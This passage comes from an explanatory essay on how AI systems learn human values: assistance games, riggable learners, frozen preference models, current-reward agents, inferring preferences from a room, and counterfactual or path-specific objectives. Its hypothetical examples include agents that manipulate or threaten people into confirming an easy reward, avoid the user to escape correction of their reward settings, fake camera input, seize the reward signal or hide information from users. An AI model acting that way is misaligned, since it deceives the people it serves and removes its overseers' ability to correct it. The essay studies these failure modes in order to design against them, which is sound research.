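Now suppose the designer treats the user's preference as a fixed fact that the robot doesn't know. Going home without asking has an expected score of 0.6, and learning the answer first raises it to 1. The robot would now take a detour to find the user, even if the detour lowered its score by up to 0.4. It is a Bayesian learner, meaning it starts with probabilities for what the user wants and updates them as evidence arrives.

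Assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, build on this idea. A human and an assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows it, so the assistant has to learn it while helping. Early versions considered at most about ten possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with roughly 10^400.

In 2016, researchers argued at length online about whether such an assistant could still have a reason to manipulate people. Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that it could, because its model of how people behave is so underspecified. An assistant that can predict and influence people might get them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor replied that these methods treat a person's values as fixed before the agent acts. If the values cannot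 depend on the agent's actions, the agent gains nothing by trying to shift its own estimate of them.

In Taylor's example, an AI assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Giving the drug is worth +5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, and withholding it is worth 0. The AI assumes that the person's later report of whether they like it is 80% reliable, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the report would be equally informative without it, so the AI withholds the drug.

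The AI gets this right partly because it makes a bad prediction. It predicts only a 44% chance that a person given heroin would say they like it, when in reality they would probably ask for more. Suppose a designer corrects the prediction but keeps the 80% rule for interpreting what people say. The AI now predicts that the drugged person will certainly say yes. That answer would raise its probability that the person likes heroin from 40% to about 73%. The learning process has become riggable, and the AI gives the drug because doing so has an expected value of about 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 = 2.3.

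Taylor suggested that Armstrong had in mind some design with one model for predicting people and another for interpreting them, but objected that this was odd and that nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn values. Armstrong replied that the argument was different. An AI with a perfectly consistent view can still go wrong if it assumes that people always choose rationally. It sees that people who have been forced to take heroin go on to take more, and concludes that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. If it threatens someone with a gun and orders them to report that they are extremely happy, it concludes that people enjoy such threats.

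This AI does not believe it has manipulated anyone, because it thinks it has discovered a preference the person had all along. Christiano's argument therefore still holds mathematically, but it does little to protect the person being threatened. Christiano replied that any learner with a bad enough model of people will perform badly, and doubted that anyone could build a good enough model. By this point the two sides disagreed mostly about whether to call the problem manipulation or a modelling error.

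### The model that data cannot supply

This model is the likelihood, which gives the probability that a person would say or do something if they had a particular set of preferences. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn it in the usual way, because it would need examples in which it could observe both behaviour and preferences, and it never observes preferences. The designer has to specify the likelihood instead.

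A common model of human choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. This may be reasonable for someone choosing lunch, but it poorly describes someone whose answers the agent has already tampered with, and the agent needs to discount those answers.

More data may not help. Taylor noted that people who like apples and people who irrationally act as if they like apples behave identically, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe a similar ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. If we send an agent a large reward because we are pleased with the state of the world, it may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased us. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the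 agent a reason to take control of the reward signal. Cohen et al. have related concerns about inverse reinforcement learning.

The likelihood must also cover what the person would have done in other circumstances. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot learns from one human action depends on the human's entire policy. For example, passing the robot a red block is informative only if the person would have passed a different block had they wanted something else. In *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a commenter who likes the approach says we don't have a satisfactory model of how preferences relate to observations. The ability to handle 10^400 possible goals makes the calculation more practical, but the likelihood could still be wrong.

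Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which is to ask what it would have concluded if the agent had followed some fixed policy. This avoids specifying a likelihood but brings other difficulties. With any method, someone still has to define the terms. If the rule is to ask a parent, "parent" and "asking" need definitions that the agent can't satisfy by, say, extracting an answer under threat.

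### What an uninfluenceable learner may still do

Even with a correct likelihood, an agent can have an incentive to seek more evidence. Everitt and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a Bayesian learner's only incentive to influence what people tell it is to make the data more informative about what those people want. One assumption is that the data aren't rewarding in themselves. If the reward function rewarded positive reviews, for instance, the agent would have an incentive to get them whether or not it learned anything from them.

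This incentive is often welcome, since it makes the delivery robot look for its user. But the answer is worth 0.4 to the robot regardless of how the robot gets it. If its possible reward functions consider only where the package goes, it will interrupt a meeting or block a doorway whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.4. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The definition of uninfluenceability doesn't exclude this, because the interrogation changes how quickly the agent learns the reward function but not the reward function itself. A designer could include people's dislike of interrogation among the possible preferences, but would have to think of it in advance.

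An assistant may also have reasons to hide things from people. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied assistants that share the human's reward function exactly, in settings where neither side sees everything. They asked when the best assistant would choose an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

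They proved that an assistant will sometimes hide information from the person it is helping. One reason is to find out what the person wants. Suppose a shopper always buys whichever of two coffees is on sale. Their purchases don't show which coffee they prefer, but they would if the assistant hid the sale. This incentive arises when people simply choose whatever has the best immediate outcome, and it disappears if they can tell the assistant their preferences directly. Another reason is to prevent mistakes. If a person makes more errors when they have all the information, the assistant may withhold some to make the decision easier. It may also hide information to signal something that only it knows.

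In these games, people who know the assistant's policy can account for the interference. They are less certain about the world than they could be, but their beliefs are not systematically wrong. Few users know an assistant's policy in this sense, so for most people the effect might be hard to distinguish from deception.

A learner can also ignore people, since it won't act on a correction it judges uninformative. This is useful when the source is unreliable, but a learner with the wrong likelihood may dismiss a correction that is sincere and accurate.

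Both properties limit only how the agent arrives at its reward function, not what that function rewards. If a designer tells a recommender from the start to maximise clicks, it has no reward function left to learn, so the process is trivially uninfluenceable. The recommender will still steer the viewer towards celebrity clips, as in the 100-step example. If the designer had told it to serve the viewer's taste and to learn that taste from clicks, the same steering would count as rigging.

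## Learning values from behaviour recorded before deployment

If a reward function depends only on what people did before an agent started acting, nothing the agent does can change it. Some designs of this kind, such as a click predictor whose training stops at launch, are modest enough for a company to build now. Others, which try to recover everything people valued before a powerful AI existed, are still only theoretical.

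### Freezing a model of the viewer

The least ambitious design is the fix that Everitt and colleagues suggested for the recommender. It scores the recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts. Freezing that model at launch is meant to remove the reward for steering users' preferences.

But a frozen model can still reward steering. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that companies commonly train click predictors on past user data, which reflect how people react to recommendations. Suppose the records include viewers who happened to watch ten celebrity clips in a row. A model that takes viewing history into account learns from these records how watching the clips changes what people click on. It will correctly predict that viewers ignore the first ten clips and click on 80% of those that follow. A recommender scored on these predictions gets 72 for steering and 40 for serving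 documentaries, exactly as it would with real clicks, even though the model hasn't changed since launch.

One way to detect this problem is to ask whether the recommender's policy would change if people reacted differently to what they watched. Suppose watching clips never made anyone like them more. The records would then show viewers ignoring most clips however many they had seen, the model would predict no gain from steering, and the recommender would recommend documentaries. So the policy does depend on how recommendations influence people, which *Discovering Agents* interprets as a sign that the system is influencing them in a goal-directed way.

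Everitt and colleagues' version avoids this because they suggest training the model on posts that people see individually. That model would be the same whether or not seeing clips makes people like them more. But both versions have the same causal influence diagram, with no path from later taste to the score, so a recommender that steers people can pass the path test. According to *Discovering Agents*, the test is reliable only if changing the process behind one variable would leave the process behind every other variable unchanged, except for the agent's decision. The version that steers people fails this condition, because a change in how tastes form would change the predicted clicks.

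Offering posts individually hides harmless effects of order as well as harmful ones. For example, a model trained only on people who hadn't seen the first episode of a series will predict that the second is unappealing.

Even a well-made frozen model only removes the incentive to change people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain when that is enough. They call something manipulable if deliberate pressure can easily do harm, and stable if undirected influence is unlikely to. A puzzle box is both, since it comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. If people's tastes are also both manipulable and stable, removing the incentive protects them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions.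 They also say that nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable. A recommender that fills several hours of someone's day may be a harder test of stability than many competing influences.

### Planning with the present reward function

Designers will eventually want to replace a frozen model, so it matters how the agent treats the replacement. In current-reward optimisation, the agent evaluates each plan using the reward function it has at the time of planning. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own code.

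Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and θ_t the reward function installed at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the expected value of

R(S_k+1; θ_k+1) + R(S_k+2; θ_k+2) + …

A current-reward agent instead maximises the expected value of

R(S_k+1; θ_k) + R(S_k+2; θ_k) + …

The ordinary agent can raise its total reward by changing later reward functions, but the current-reward agent can't, because θ_k is already set when it chooses its action.

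This doesn't determine whether the agent will let people correct it. Suppose the settings in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld initially reward rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands between the agent and the objects, and the settings switch to their correct values if the agent steps on the user's tile. Whether the agent allows this correction depends on how it forecasts its own behaviour.

If the agent's forecasts include the effects of later changes to its reward function, it will predict that meeting the user would lead it to collect diamonds, which score badly under its current settings. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the settings unchanged and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

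If the agent plans as if its present reward function would govern everything it does later, it expects to lose no reward by meeting the user. It therefore heads straight for the rocks and passes the user on the way. The meeting corrects its settings, and from then on it gathers diamonds.

| Agent | What it does about its settings | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Makes both rocks and diamonds score +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
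| Current-reward agent that plans for its own later changes | Avoids the user and leaves the settings alone | Rocks |
| Current-reward agent that ignores its own later changes | Passes the user and leaves the settings alone | Diamonds |
| Bayesian learner that trusts the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The agent that ignores later changes does well here partly because of where the user is standing. It has no reason to either avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on gathering rocks. It also doesn't prepare for a change of goal. Even if the user were likely to ask for diamonds tomorrow, the agent might push a diamond out of reach to save a step on its way to a rock. A Bayesian learner would be more careful, because it plans for several possible reward functions.

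A recommender can protect its reward function by influencing the viewer. Suppose the reward function is a model of the viewer's taste that the company retrains every month on recent clicks, and the current model favours documentaries. A recommender that plans for the retraining would score highest under the current model if next month's clicks also favoured documentaries, so it has an incentive to keep the viewer away from anything that might change their mind. This is one route to lock-in. A recommender that ignores the retraining lacks this incentive. If a friend persuades the viewer to prefer short videos, it will serve short videos once the model is retrained.

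A designer may get either kind of agent without choosing it, because analyses reported by Everitt and colleagues suggest that the kind depends on the learning algorithm. SARSA values an action by what the agent actually does next, so some versions of it may naturally take later changes into account. Q-learning may naturally ignore them, because it values an action as if the best available action will follow. A designer more worried about accidental damage to the reward function might prefer an agent that takes later changes into account, while one who wants to keep the ability to correct the agent would prefer an agent that ignores them.

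Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An agent that plans for its own changes might also alter its reward function just to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

### Inferring preferences from a room

Current-reward optimisation takes the reward function as given, and a frozen click predictor covers only clicks. A household robot needs to know many preferences that nobody has written down. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes inferring some of them from the state of the home when the robot is switched on. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. But Alice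 has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer that she does.

The method needs a snapshot of the room, s_0, and a model of how actions change the room. It also needs a list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, and an assumption about how many steps, T, Alice has been acting. It produces a set of weights, θ, one for each feature, and the reward for any state is the weighted sum of its features. For any candidate weights, the probability of the snapshot is

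P(s_0 | θ) = Σ P(s_−T) × Π π(a_t | s_t, θ) × P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that ends in s_0, and the product runs over the steps from −T to −1. The first factor is the probability of the room's starting state. Inside the product, π is the probability that Alice would take each action if θ described her preferences, and the last factor is the probability that the action would have the effect it did. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, so she makes occasional mistakes. The algorithm searches for the weights θ that best explain the snapshot, mildly favouring small weights.

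An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only if someone who didn't care might have broken it. As a simplified example, suppose the shortest route to a door runs over the vase, and someone who doesn't care about vases takes that route half the time. The vase then has a (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, chance of surviving ten trips. If Alice cares enough to walk around it 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%, so an intact vase is roughly 900 times more likely if she cares. But if the vase stands in a corner that she never passes, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares from finding it intact.

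The same reasoning can reveal tasks as well as things to avoid. If a basket of apples stands near an apple tree, the robot can infer that Alice wants to harvest apples because, as *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains, "the apples didn't walk into the basket themselves". A layer of dust on the vase, however, is not evidence that Alice likes dust, because it settles without any effort from her and would be there under most reward functions.

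Shah and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds by adding the inferred reward to an incomplete instruction, with a tuned weight to balance the two. They compared it with following the instruction alone and with adding either of two penalties for side effects, one for any change to the features of the room and the other for actions that made other states harder to reach.

| Test | Instruction alone | Penalty for changing features | Penalty for making states harder to reach | Inferred preferences |
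|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reach a door without breaking a vase or a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without an instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train running, as instructed | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
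| Keep the train running without an instruction to do so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the test with the moving train, the robot that avoided all changes broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. The algorithm that inferred preferences put no weight on the train's position, since the position didn't help explain the snapshot.

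The algorithm failed only with the distant vase, because it was given Alice's starting point. No sensible route from there passed the vase, so the algorithm had no evidence that she cared about it. When the researchers withheld her starting point and had the algorithm consider every possible one, some of the routes led past the vase. The fact that it was unbroken then became evidence that she cared about it, and the robot avoided it. This improvement depended on the algorithm counting trips that Alice had never made.

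What the robot learns also depends on T, the number of steps it assumes Alice has taken. If T is only one or two, almost any goal could explain her behaviour. If T is too long, the robot still tends to learn what to leave alone, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it can miss tasks. If it assumes Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, it will infer that she didn't want apples very much. In these tests, the worst effect of a wrong T was that the robot followed only the instruction.

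The inferred reward tends to favour leaving the room as it is, while nearly every instruction requires some change. Adding the two rewards is a crude compromise, and Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have the robot ask Alice when the rewards conflict. The method also misses preferences that are satisfied without human effort. We want the air to contain oxygen, but people didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that we care about it. This matters little for a household robot but much more for a system that could affect the atmosphere.

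### Simulating the past in larger environments

A realistic environment has too many possible pasts to sum over. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with samples. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, simulates backwards from the snapshot, using learned models to estimate the previous action and state at each step. It then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reached, predicting what someone acting on the current reward estimate would do. It increases the weight of features that are more common in the backward simulations and decreases the weight of those more common in the forward ones.

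For example, suppose the snapshot shows an intact vase, but the algorithm currently estimates that Alice wants it broken. The vase is intact throughout the backward simulations, because they must end in the snapshot. In the forward simulations, Alice breaks it. The algorithm therefore increases the reward for intact vases, and it keeps adjusting the reward until the two sets of simulations agree.

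Lindner and colleagues use a separate neural network to supply the features, because a single state contains too little information to learn both the features and their weights. An algorithm that tried to learn both from the snapshot might learn to reward only that exact state.

They tested the method on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. First they trained a policy on the true reward and took snapshots of it in action, including how fast each joint was moving. Deep RLSP had to infer the reward from these snapshots. The researchers compared it with a simpler method, called AverageFeatures, which rewards states for having features like those in the snapshots and ignores how the body got there. Higher scores are better:

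| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 snapshot | Deep RLSP, 10 snapshots | AverageFeatures, 10 snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 3 |

Deep RLSP could learn from a single snapshot, but simulating the past did not always improve the results. The simpler method, AverageFeatures, did much better at running backwards, probably because a snapshot of a body moving backwards at speed already shows the goal. Simulation was more useful for less obvious skills. From one snapshot, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell over, while AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. A leaping gait was harder, and Deep RLSP needed about 50 snapshots to match it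 closely.

These tests don't show that a real home reveals what its occupants want. The snapshots came from policies trained to maximise a known reward, whereas homes are full of compromises, unfinished jobs and several people's belongings. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a single person shaped the environment. Errors also build up in the backward simulations, so the simulations for skills such as balancing went back no more than ten steps.

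### Directing a powerful AI at people in the past

A much more capable AI would need a goal that covers everything people care about, and no one can list all the features such a goal would need. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, avoids the list by defining the goal through a process that would work out what is good. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

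Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this into a precise specification. It uses detailed recordings of a real person to define a mathematical model of them, favouring simple programs that reproduce the recordings. The modelled person is then placed in an imaginary environment, with enormous computing power and as much time as they need, and is asked to write down a utility function, which is a rule for scoring possible worlds. The AI's goal is to maximise the function they would write.

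The AI doesn't have to run this deliberation. Its target is the result of a fixed calculation, like the trillionth digit of pi, and the AI can estimate it without completing the calculation. No action can change that result. The recordings that define the model already exist, so manipulating the living person would be pointless.

Christiano doesn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that didn't obviously lead to terrible results when an AI pursued it without caveats. A simple program could reproduce the recordings and still behave unlike the person in situations the recordings don't cover. An isolated person with vast computing power might also go mad, or create something inside the simulation that takes control of the answer.

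The discussion of *an argument against indirect normativity* raises a related worry about basilisks, which are ideas that harm the people who think about them. The usual example is a hypothetical powerful agent that threatens anyone who imagines it in enough detail. Someone who deliberates for millions of years could encounter such a threat and let it shape the utility function. One commenter agreed that this was a weakness and added that similar problems exist without basilisks.

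In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI infers who its users are instead of relying on a recording of them. It considers hypotheses about the universe and works out which programs, including human minds, would be running under each one. It then looks for its precursors, roughly the agents that were already running before it and whose choices led to its existence. It selects the precursors most likely to be its users, infers their utility functions and acts to satisfy them. If the AI later alters people's minds, the target stays the same because the altered people are not its precursors. Taking people apart would not change the target either, because the same programs would still have been running before the AI existed.

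To infer a utility function, U, the AI asks how well a program pursues it compared with a policy chosen at random:

weight of U ∝ 2^−K(U) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The formula favours goals that are simple and that the program achieves unusually well. For example, if only one random policy in a million would do as well, the weight rises by a factor of a million, which offsets about 20 extra bits of description. Because the AI looks at the whole program, not just a few recorded actions, it should have more evidence to use when the person faces a new situation.

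PreDCA depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about a physical world that contains it. Kosoy has said that the method for inferring utility functions needs much more research. A person may not have a single utility function, since they can want something and also want to stop wanting it. Many people other than the user, including colleagues and parents, would count as precursors, so the proposal needs a reliable way to identify the user among them.

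Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the organisation Orthogonal, was unsure whether the mathematics would pick out the part of the user's mind that we care about. Her alternative, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses a task the user completes before the AI is built. The user receives a file of random data, the question, and spends a fixed period, such as a day, producing another file, the answer. The AI's goal refers to the answer the user would have written if the file had contained a different question, such as how the AI should score its actions. If a day is too short, the answer can specify another question for the user to work on during that same day, so the work can continue across many imagined days.

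The AI has to locate the two files in a mathematical description of the universe. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* does this with a "carver", which separates the question data from the rest of a world and provides a way to replace it. A matching procedure extracts the answer. These procedures will return garbage in most other worlds, and the hope is that the correct results agree often enough to outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson later wrote out the whole scheme as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, which they believe includes most of the critical details.

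The real interval ends before the AI starts, so the AI cannot interfere with it. The imagined versions are less secure. Critics pointed out that strange ideas could spread from one imagined day to the next, or that someone in an imagined world could build a hostile AI that took control of the answer. Leake considered the first problem unlikely and hoped the second wouldn't arise in such a short period. A more practical objection is that an AI probably has to be far more capable than humans before it can pursue this goal at all, so developers would have no weaker version to test for mistakes.

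### Altered records and ambiguous behaviour

An agent can't change the past, but it learns about the past from files, photographs and people's memories, which it may be able to change. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how the designer defines the reward. Suppose the recommender is rewarded for satisfying the taste the viewer had on launch day. Editing the viewing log wouldn't change that taste and would only make the recommender's information worse, so it would do better to protect the log. But if its reward is a score that a program calculates from the log, it can score higher by rewriting the log to show a taste that is easier to satisfy. A designer could easily describe both systems as learning from the past.

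Freezing the evaluator doesn't protect its current observations from tampering, either. In a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, Everitt and colleagues gave the agent a camera and rewarded it for the diamonds visible in the goal area. The reward function never changes and correctly values diamonds, but the agent can attach fake diamonds to the camera lens. Its best strategy is to cover the lens with them and point the camera at the goal area.

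One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to have the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that has put fake diamonds on its lens can still predict where the real ones are, because it would see them if it cleared the lens. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Designers can also isolate or encrypt the system that calculates rewards, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect these defences to keep working as agents become more capable.

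A perfectly preserved record can still be ambiguous. The usual formula for the probability of picking one option over another can include a second unknown, β:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−βΔ)

Here Δ is how much more the viewer values a documentary than a clip, and β is how consistently they choose what they value. If the viewer picks the documentary 73% of the time, Δ and β could both be 1, or Δ could be 2 and β 0.5. In the second case, the viewer cares twice as much but chooses less consistently. A million more choices between the same two videos would make the 73% estimate more accurate but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters when the system has to weigh this preference against another, such as how much the viewer minds losing an hour of sleep.

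The toy train shows a similar problem. At the start of Alice's past there were two batteries, and in the snapshot there was only one, with the train still running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted a running train and also that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain why she had used one. This did no harm in a gridworld where the only thing to do with a battery was put it in the train. In a real house, a robot with the same belief might throw the spare batteries away. (Earlier AI systems may also have shaped the behaviour in a record, which makes it harder still to interpret.)

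Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The room would look much the same if he didn't mind the mess. Seeing what he does with a free afternoon might show whether he minds, but if he had none before the robot arrived, the frozen evidence can't include one. The robot could ask him, but his answer would be new evidence, given in response to a question the robot chose.

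## Using the preferences people would have had without the agent

Bob's messy room doesn't show whether he minds the mess, and his answer might depend on how the robot chose to ask him. A designer can remove that choice by defining the robot's goal in advance in terms of what Bob would say if the robot asked him a particular question, in a particular way, on his first free afternoon. Unlike a frozen record, his answer can reflect things that happen after he switches the robot on, but nothing the robot actually does can change what he would have said.

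### Fixing a default policy

Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into a construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer starts with a learning process ρ, which may be riggable, and chooses a default policy π, which the agent need not follow. In each possible environment μ, the probability of a reward function R is then

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h_n | π, μ) × P(R | h_n, ρ), summed over complete histories h_n

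The first factor is the probability that the default policy would have led to the history h_n in that environment. The second is the probability that the original process would have produced R after that history. Neither factor includes the agent's actual policy, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

Suppose the default for the child who asks a parent about a career is to ask the mother. In the environment BD, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the default would have led to R_B. The child can still ask the father, but his answer no longer affects the reward function. BD now has a definite reward function because the designer chose which parent's answer determines it.

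A twin-network diagram of the construction contains two copies of the world. The agent acts as it chooses in the first copy and follows the default policy in the second. The copies share the background facts that the agent can't affect, such as what the user was like beforehand. The agent is scored on the state of the world in the first copy, using the reward function from the second. No arrow leads from the agent's decisions in the first copy to the second, so it can't gain by changing the reward function. It can still gain by observing people, because what they do in the real world is evidence of what they would have done under the default policy.

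That evidence is useful only if the same causal mechanisms operate in both copies and the agent can learn them. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the settings switch to rewarding diamonds when the agent steps on the user's tile. An agent that has seen this happen can predict that a default policy of walking to the user and staying there would have switched the settings to diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

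The designer doesn't have to supply a likelihood, because the agent only has to learn how people respond to its actions, which it can observe. But people's responses are less stable than the rules of a grid. If a year with an assistant changes how someone gives feedback, the agent observes a different mechanism from the one that would have operated under the default.

### Asking the parents in a grid

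Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting position, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The agent asks a parent by entering their square. It gets 10 for the money if banking is the right career, gets 1 for the stethoscope if medicine is, and loses 0.1 each turn. Until it asks a parent, it gives the two careers equal weight.

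The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so its target is the answer she would give. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning and treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent believes beforehand | What the standard agent does | Its true score | What the counterfactual agent does | Its true score |
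|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| The parents answer independently | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 2.45 | Asks the mother, then follows her advice | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 |

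In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning rule counts only answers it has received, so it wastes four turns getting hers. In the second case, it also knows the answer, and it avoids asking because hearing "doctor" would leave it with a reward function under which it could earn at most 1. Under its mixture of the two careers' reward functions, the money is worth 4.9 after subtracting the penalty for the turn.

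In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and expects to score 5.2. But when the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3.

These scores depend on the researchers' choice of the mother as the default. If they had chosen the father, the counterfactual agent in the first case would have taken the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The standard agent, which went to the mother and then to the money, would have scored −0.5. The construction stops the agent from choosing which parent counts, but it gives the designer no reason to prefer either parent.

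### Ignoring effects that pass through delicate things

A designer can also apply the comparison to only part of the world. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if an agent can manipulate it and a good reward for it is hard to write. Political views are one example, since it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. A market price can be another, because an agent that deliberately moved it might be breaking the law.

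Their path-specific objective scores each action a as if the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have after a default action ā:

score of a = U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward. If Z is a viewer's taste, a recommendation gets credit for clicks that come from the taste the viewer would have had anyway, but not for clicks that depend on a taste the recommendation created. Its other effects count as usual.

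The designer needs some estimate of Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate how the delicate part would develop under a trusted policy. This is the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline:** use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, for example that people's favourite topics grow on them slightly each week.
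- **Fixed state:** assume that the delicate part stays as it is. A frozen model of the viewer's preferences works this way.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The agent gets 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but someone is standing on the shorter path beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water to get past. An ordinary agent does this. Their method treats the person's position as delicate and fixed, so the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still blocking it, and takes the long way instead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for pushing would also work here, but their method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

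The agent does adapt to changes it didn't plan. In one version it takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. The short way is then open, and the agent takes it. The researchers think we would often want this. Similarly, a recommender that updates its baseline would start serving clips if a friend persuaded the viewer to prefer them. But it would also adapt to its own side effects. If its ordinary recommendations shifted the viewer's taste slightly each day, each new baseline would start from the shifted taste.

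Farquhar and colleagues then used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, in which readers become more interested in whatever topics they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate, but let the recommenders build loyalty to the site by serving readers well. Population-based training selected which recommenders to copy by scoring them using baseline interests instead of the readers' actual ones.

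All three baselines slowed the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The policy baseline, which imagined a recommender choosing topics at random, did marginally better than the other two. (Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later.)

The new objective removed the reward for changing people, but the simulated readers' interests kept drifting, because even a completely random recommender changed them. Accurate recommenders changed them faster, since they kept showing readers their favourite topics.

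### Why experiments can't supply the answer

Instead of simulating the baseline, a company could try to measure it by showing some viewers the default recommendations and comparing those viewers with everyone else. Farquhar and colleagues explain that this can identify a path-specific effect over one step, but generally not over several.

The difficulty arises when an early event affects the score in two ways, only one of which should count. Suppose tonight's recommendation affects whether a viewer stays up late. Staying up late produces more clicks, which should count, but it also gives the viewer a taste for thrillers, which should not. To score a celebrity clip, the designer needs to know what would happen if the viewer stayed up as late as the clip would make them but had the taste a documentary would have given them, and nobody can observe a viewer in that condition.

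More data wouldn't help, as a numerical example shows. Suppose viewers click only if they stay up late and like thrillers, and they come to like thrillers only by staying up late. An experiment finds that half of viewers stay up after a clip and half stay up after a documentary. The clip's score is the share of viewers who would stay up after the clip and would like thrillers after the documentary. If the same people stay up in both cases, the score is 0.5. If the clip keeps up exactly the people who would have gone to bed after a documentary, the score is 0. Both populations would give the same results in any experiment, because a viewer's first recommendation tonight can be a clip or a documentary but not both.

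The designer can get a number by adding an assumption. For example, if the two outcomes are independent, the score is 0.25. A programmer can make such an assumption true in a simulation, but for real viewers it is a guess.

A bad guess about what a viewer's taste would have been without the recommender doesn't bring back the incentive to manipulate. As long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the recommender does, the recommender can't gain by changing the viewer's real taste. But it may serve a taste that the viewer would never have had.

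### Predicting how users would change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate natural baselines from data that platforms already collect. They trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had offered and what users had chosen. The network estimates a user's preferences from their history, and it is trained to make those estimates better predict the user's next choice.

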